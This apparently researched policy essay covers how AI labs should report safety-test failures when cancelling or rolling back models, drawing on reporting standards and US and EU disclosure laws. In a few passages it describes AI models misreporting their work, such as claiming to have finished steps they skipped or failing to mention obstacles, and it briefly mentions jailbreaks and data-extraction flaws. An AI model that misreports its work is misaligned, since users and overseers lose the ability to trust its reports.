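Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) studied what happens when a company reveals its own bad news before others can, which lawyers and publicists call "stealing thunder". In their experiment, people who learned of a problem from the company itself considered the company more credible than people who learned of it from another source, and this made the crisis seem less severe.

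Applying either study to AI labs is an inference. A teacher who uses AI to mark essays hasn't failed a safety test, and a company in an ordinary crisis is already selling the faulty product, whereas OpenAI had never sold GPT-6.1 Astra. The two studies also made different comparisons. For the person with the secret, silence that nobody discovers is the best outcome, voluntary disclosure is worse, and exposure by somebody else is the worst. Researchers could test the question directly by giving randomly chosen groups different announcements about the same cancelled model. One group might read only that it "didn't meet the bar", another might also get a failure rate, and a third might get that rate and a competitor's. Comparing the groups' trust in the lab would show whether publishing a failure rate raises or lowers it, and whether adding the competitor's rate changes that effect.

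### Whether harsh reactions discourage candour

If people punish labs for reporting faults, labs may report fewer of them. Anthropic has the best claim to have suffered for its openness. Its warnings about Mythos worried officials in Washington, and by June some of Trump's allies were blaming the company and Amodei for the need for closer government scrutiny, the Los Angeles Times reported. Sacks also used Anthropic's description of Mythos to defend the government's action against Fable 5. Some Anthropic investors also wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to a report in The Information cited by Axios.

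Rob Walker's branding column for Fast Company made a similar case from the point of view of marketing.

Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* argued in May that AI companies damage their own brand by reminding customers of the dangers with every new product. One example was the report OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, which had a section on how people might misuse the model to make bombs or mix dangerous chemicals. The column cites an NBC poll from March in which 57 per cent of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. That is weak evidence that the warnings are to blame, because people also worry about jobs, cheating and energy use. The column accepts that companies shouldn't hide the risks of their products.

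OpenAI's wording in late June may reflect some of this pressure. Two weeks after the government's order against Anthropic, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the administration's request. It emphasised that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model didn't cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products, so it had good reason to describe its model this way. But the description may simply have been accurate, and OpenAI did admit that there could be unforeseen risks. Six weeks later, it volunteered that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. That disclosure is hard to explain if fear of the government was keeping OpenAI quiet.

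Labs kept disclosing bad news after that summer. Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models in August, and in November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at mentioning obstacles. Reactions to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra were not especially harsh. The three British scientists and Van Hollen welcomed it. Barez, Newman-Griffis and Van Hollen objected mainly that companies still make these decisions without independent oversight or binding rules. The Free Press Journal noted that nobody had named the two safety tests on which the model did worse. Another Anthropic investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible, and wondered who else in the industry would be willing or able to be so open.

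So there is little sign that labs have stopped announcing problems, but they might still give less detail. A simple calculation shows where this is most likely. Suppose that admitting a fault costs a lab D in lost trust and business, that having somebody else expose it costs E, and that q is the probability of exposure if the lab stays silent. Leaving aside honesty and legal duties, the lab does better by admitting the fault when

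D < q × E

As an invented example, if admitting a fault does a lab 10 units of harm (D) and having it exposed does 40 (E), the lab should admit the fault when the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. If harsh reactions to candour raise D to 30, the chance has to be above 75 per cent.

When a model is on sale, its faults are often almost certain to come out. Users had already found the flattery in the GPT-4o update when OpenAI explained it, so even a very hostile reaction would have given OpenAI little reason to stay silent. By contrast, outsiders can't test GPT-6.1 Astra and would probably learn its failure rates only from a leak. Punishing labs for candour should therefore discourage disclosure most when they hold a model back. The lack of published figures for GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this prediction, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI having no routine for reporting on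 cancelled models. Embedded evaluators with a right to publish would raise the chance of exposure for withheld models too, giving labs less reason to stay silent.

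## What a report must contain and what the law requires

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting AI safety tests. A lab could use them to explain why it held back a model, but it would need to adapt them somewhat because they were designed mainly for released models and research papers. Similarly, most legal duties to inform the public in California, New York and the EU begin when a company releases a model.

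### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for how system cards report benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist's 28 criteria concern the threat behind each test, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, the results, the baseline and the interpretation. A card earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

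Under STREAM, a lab should state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one example, a lab registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent on a multiple-choice laboratory test would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because novices score 60 per cent. A higher score would only mean that the lab needed to test further. The lab should also report the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, the number of runs, any notable disagreement about the results, and how much time staff had to interpret them before release.

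In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied these criteria to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the results show what labs did without it. For the test each card reported best, the o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude card 11 of 23 and the Gemini card 5 of 19. Between them, the cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each lab could improve a good deal by copying the others. No card met the other seven, which included giving an example question and saying what evidence would prove the lab's conclusion wrong. All three graders had helped write STREAM, but they invited the labs to dispute the scores.

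Missing details can change how readers interpret a result. The o3 card reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test where the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, used a harder version that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader of the card would have thought the newer model was no better at virology. OpenAI did disclose which version it used, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only later, but OpenAI didn't warn readers in the card that the easier version might hide an improvement.

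STREAM doesn't yet cover red-teaming. It also measures only the quality of reporting, so a complete account of a badly designed test can get full marks.

### The 2026 proposal for epistemic norms

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a broader code that does cover red-teaming. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out eight principles. Scorers give a piece of research 0, 1 or 2 on each, choosing the lower mark when in doubt.

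To score 2 for red-teaming, a report must describe the threat and the parts of the system under attack, explain how the testers designed the attacks and what limits they worked under, and include both successes and failures. It must also give others the means to reproduce the results, or explain why it can't. Testing that lacks a clear threat, a systematic method or reproducible records scores 1. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra would score 1 at best, because it named the faults but didn't describe the tests.

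A lab can keep material secret and still score 2 for transparency if it follows a protocol. The protocol requires the lab to list what it is withholding, give its reasons, explain how it is limiting the danger, say who can get access, and name a date or condition for reconsidering. Navaie describes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release.

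A committee with at least one safety reviewer who has no connection to the study decides on each restriction. It must record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of disclosure applies, and when to review the decision. If any of these is missing, the lab shouldn't get permission to withhold the material. The members sign a public log, and outsiders can challenge the restriction. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to give a reason for keeping the GPT-6.1 Astra failure rates private.

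Navaie tried the scoring on eight influential papers, including OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. The two papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation averaged 1.5 on red-teaming but 0 on transparency, full reporting and independent verification. None of the eight scored above 0 on accounting for uncertainty. These scores are a rough guide, because Navaie chose the papers and a second person scored just three of them.

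Navaie calls the code a proposal whose benefits nobody has yet demonstrated, and no lab appears to have adopted it. It also needs some editing, because the eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in the list of duties but "decision relevance" in the scoring guide, and the two have different requirements. The protocol for withheld material is the part most worth adopting, because labs have good reasons to keep some material secret but no agreed way to justify doing so.

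### Flaw reports and coordinated disclosure

Some findings come from outsiders, like Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a standard template for reporting such flaws and a centre that sends each report to everyone affected. Subscribers would choose which tags to follow, so Meta could receive every report about its Llama models and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity. Majumdar and colleagues also want legal protection (safe harbour) for people who test AI systems in good faith. Their proposal draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues.

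Sinha and colleagues describe a case where better coordination might have helped. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

Sinha and colleagues also want AI red teams to adopt "rules of engagement", which cyber red teams and their clients agree on before a test. The client sets the scope and the threats to imitate, gives the testers legal protection, and lets them publish after a grace period. In return, the testers stay within the agreed limits and follow the disclosure policy. None of the 99 AI red-teaming papers covered in one review described this stage. Written rules would also help readers of a hold notice, because they would record the testers' plans before anyone knew the result.

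Supporters of separate disclosure centres for AI argue that AI flaws are too different from software bugs for the existing system to handle. Sinha and colleagues disagree, because attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest. They suggest treating an unfixable weakness as a class and separately recording each attack that exploits it, much as security databases already do. A lab could then report accurately that it had blocked one jailbreak but not the whole class.

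### How safety frameworks scored

A hold notice is easier to judge if the lab's safety framework already states what result would stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI 16 and Cohere, in last place, 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

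The companies did best at explaining who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for this. None scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. A reader of these frameworks could therefore find out who would order a hold, but usually not what result would trigger one. All 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

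The scores measure what companies commit to in writing, not what they do. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company with good safety practices and a short document would score badly. Small differences in rank also mean little. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind largely because Meta's wording was firmer. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its document that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

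### What a hold or rollback notice should state

The list below combines these standards with the gaps in the labs' own announcements.

| Item | What the lab should state | What a reader can then rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | The fault was found in a different model, or only in a form that customers never get |
| Threat | The harm, and whether it needs a malicious user | "Safety concerns" refers to some other kind of problem |
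| Test | The task, what counted as a failure, and how many other tests the lab ran | The lab picked one alarming result out of many |
| Effort | The testers' time, skill, tools and access | A quick search missed most of the problem |
| Number of runs | Total runs and separate scenarios | The result comes from a few odd cases |
| Result with uncertainty | The count, the rate and a confidence interval | Chance alone explains the headline figure |
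| Baseline | The same test on a model already in use | The held model is no worse than what people already have |
| Pass mark | The result that would have been acceptable, and when the lab set it | The lab moved the mark after seeing the score |
| Testers and their interests | Who tested, who paid, and who may publish | An evaluator has a conflict of interest that readers don't know about |
| Items withheld | What is missing, why, who has seen it, and when the lab will review this | The lab has left something out without saying so |
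| Condition for release | The test, the result needed, and who will run it | The lab can release the same model later without fixing it |

A reader can rule these things out only if the notice is truthful, which is why the testers' independence matters so much.

It is easy to overlook how many other tests the lab ran. Suppose a lab runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. One failed test out of 20 is therefore weak evidence of a problem, much weaker than a failure in the only test run.

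A rollback notice should also give the dates when people were using the faulty version and identify the work they should check. If an agent has been misreporting its work for three weeks, its users need those dates to find the affected work.

### A model notice

This notice is an illustration. The company, the evaluator, the models and all the numbers are invented.

- **Decision:** On 12 May, Northfield AI cancelled the June release of Larkspur 3. Only the staff investigating the fault still use the model.
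- **Model version:** Larkspur 3, build of 28 April, with all customer safeguards on.
- **Threat:** The model sometimes tells users that it has finished work it skipped. They might then rely on software that nobody has tested. This can happen without a malicious user.
- **Test:** We gave the model 400 programming tasks, each with one step it couldn't complete, such as a check that needed a missing password. We counted a failure if its final report said or implied that it had completed the step. The model passed our 11 other behaviour tests.
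- **Effort:** Two engineers spent three weeks writing the tasks. The model had the same tools as customers and up to two hours per task. Nothing in the instructions encouraged it to hide a problem.
- **Number of runs:** 400, one for each task.
- **Result:** 56 failures, or 14.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 10.6 to 17.4). Two people read every final report. In 30 runs the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Without those runs, the rate was 14.1 per cent.
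- **Baseline:** Larkspur 2, which is on sale, failed 18 of the same 400 tasks, or 4.5 per cent (2.5 to 6.5).
- **Pass mark:** At most 22 failures. We set this on 2 March and published a hash of it that day.
- **Testers:** Our staff ran the test. Brightwater, an outside evaluator, repeated 100 tasks and counted 13 failures. We paid Brightwater a fixed fee, and it may publish its findings without our approval.
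- **Items withheld:** We have published ten tasks and withheld 390, because future models might train on them. Brightwater has the full set. We will review this decision in 12 months.
- **Condition for release:** A retrained version must fail no more than 22 of 400 new tasks, which Brightwater will write and run.

Larkspur 3 was about three times as likely as the model on sale to misreport its work on this test, and chance can't explain the difference. But the 14 per cent rate doesn't predict what customers would see, because every task in the test contained an impossible step. If one real task in 20 had such a step and Larkspur 3 behaved the same way, it would misreport its work in about 0.7 per cent of tasks.

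Northfield has set a cautious pass mark, accepting some unnecessary delays to keep the risk of releasing a very unreliable model very small. A model with a true failure rate of 14 per cent would almost never pass, but one with the same true rate as Larkspur 2, 4.5 per cent, would still fail the test about one time in seven through bad luck.

### What a lab can keep secret

Northfield had little to leave out of its notice because its test was about honesty. A notice about hacking or biology would have to leave out more, but a lab can replace most dangerous details with harmless ones.

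| Detail to withhold | What to publish instead |
|---|---|
| Names of products with unpatched flaws | The kind of product, the number of targets and successes, and a date for naming them |
| The wording of a jailbreak | How many kinds of request it works on, how long it took to find, and a severity rating such as Anthropic's CJS level |
| Questions about dangerous pathogens | The number of questions, human experts' scores, and one example with the sensitive parts blacked out |
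| How a monitor works | The number of planted cases and roughly how many the monitor caught |

OpenAI showed that a lab can report test results without revealing sensitive details. It published how many targets GPT-6 Astra broke in its Sandbox Bench test but did not name them. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a biology question with the pathogen and method blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of answer the test requires, and the example includes a note that the question is of about average difficulty.

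STREAM lets a lab omit details that even vetted readers of a public report shouldn't see. The lab loses no marks if it gives those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The statement should specify what the body checked, because confirming only that it has seen the evidence doesn't tell readers whether the evidence was good.

The number of runs, the baseline and the pass mark should almost always stay in, since they rarely help an attacker.

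### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a "frontier" model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

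The duty to publish this report begins with release, so a developer that cancels a model doesn't have to publish one. The nearest substitute is that developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These summaries could cover a model used only by staff, such as Anthropic's Model 2, but they don't go to the public.

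Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office, normally within 15 days. From 2027 the office will publish annual reports on these incidents, containing only anonymised and combined information (DLA Piper, 2025). Legislators narrowed the definition so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A bad test result on an unreleased model would therefore usually not count.

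The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), large developers are also liable if they fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

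Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The ban on false statements probably covers OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. It might not cover the company's remarks about GPT-6.1 Astra's authorisation and reporting, because ordinary misreporting is unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

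### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that a few important differences remain. Developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk (2026). When Hochul first signed the Act, she announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's. The announced penalties for false statements or missing reports were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

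The Act could eventually do more for readers of hold notices than California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules as well as enforce them. The department might use that power to specify what a useful disclosure contains. An earlier version of the Act, described by the National Law Review, banned knowingly making materially misleading omissions in required documents. That ban would cover a notice that is accurate in what it states but omits the most important result.

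Both states' laws face federal opposition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

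### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Under the Code, they also give the office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the EU market, and report serious incidents. The office receives the full documents, and the public may get summaries.

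The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Grounds for a fine include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

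This gives companies a strong reason to be truthful with the regulator. It does less to keep their press statements truthful, because this part of the Act concerns what they tell the Commission. A company that cancels a model before selling it in the EU may also never have to write the report on it.

### Consumer protection and securities law

Two older US laws cover what labs tell customers and investors. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Section 5 could apply if a lab promised customers that its agents report their work accurately while its own tests showed otherwise, so it is more relevant to models a lab sells than to those it cancels. It doesn't require labs to publish test results.

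In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can use a subpoena to get the records behind a vague announcement, but the public usually sees them only if the case leads to a lawsuit or settlement. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, and breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

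Securities law matters because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. When a company sells shares, Rule 10b-5 bans false statements about important facts and half-truths, which mislead by leaving out an important fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break the part of the rule that covers such statements, so a lab could say nothing about a failed test. But if a model had failed a test badly, telling investors that the lab had delayed it purely out of caution could be a half-truth.

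The rules are stricter for the document that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important false statement or the omission of a required fact, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If a lab's future sales depended on a model it had just cancelled, the filing might have to describe the problem in more detail than the lab gave journalists.

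| Law | What the company must report | To whom | Does the public see it? | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, release reports, incidents, assessments of internal use | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for the last two | Framework and release reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Disclosures, risk documents, incidents | The state; the public for risk documents | Risk documents | Announced as up to $1 million, then $3 million |
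| EU AI Act and Code | Framework, model reports, serious incidents | The AI Office | At most, summaries | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, for misleading the Commission |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Nothing routinely; documents if subpoenaed | The FTC | Usually not | An order first, then fines for breaking it |
| Securities law | Important facts for investors | Investors; the SEC for a public offering | Yes, for a public offering | Damages to investors; SEC penalties |

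None of these laws specifically requires a lab to publish a failure rate, a baseline or a pass mark when it cancels a model. A lab could leave out nearly everything that Northfield included in its notice and still comply.

### Objections to fuller notices

Cost is the simplest objection. McCaslin and colleagues reply that labs can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, because a lab that has tested a model properly already has the information. This is convincing for a cancelled model, since somebody must have looked at the results to cancel it. Having outsiders repeat the tests is more expensive, and a lab that pays for this may fall behind competitors that don't. Navaie therefore suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute important claims, and that regulators write such requirements into existing rules. A lab could also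 limit the outside repeat to a sample, as Northfield did.

A lab that finds a serious fault in a model people are using should withdraw the model that day, without waiting for reliable figures. It could immediately publish a notice that names the version, describes the threat, advises users and marks the result as preliminary, then complete the notice within a month. OpenAI's two posts about the GPT-4o rollback, three days apart, followed roughly this pattern.

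Some critics worry that detailed reports will help attackers. Redaction and controlled access address most of this concern, but a lab could also use them to hide embarrassing results. Navaie's signed public log makes that harder because someone has to sign the reason for withholding material. The log could be risky if it revealed an unpatched flaw in a particular product, so entries should identify the withheld material only by kind.

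Labs might also learn to fill in the form without improving their tests. STREAM can't prevent this, because it doesn't grade the tests. Navaie proposes random audits, independent checks of claims chosen by lottery, and a public place to report errors. Journals and funders could impose these on academics, but they have little power over a company that announces its decision to a newspaper. For labs, a regulator or embedded evaluators with a right to publish would have to do this work. Even a form filled in grudgingly would be of some use, because readers can spot an empty box for "number of runs" more easily than a missing sentence in a press statement.

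The most difficult objection is that lawyers will make the statements vaguer. A lab can be punished for saying a model failed 14 per cent of tests if the true figure was 30, but hardly for saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". California's law creates a similar problem. It penalises companies that break their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to lawsuits, but argue that this is part of being accountable.

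California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should prevent a penalty for an honest mistake in a published rate. But it protects vague statements equally well, so it gives lawyers no reason to prefer a number. A law that required reports to state the number of runs, the baseline and the pass mark would change lawyers' advice, because leaving them out would be a violation too.
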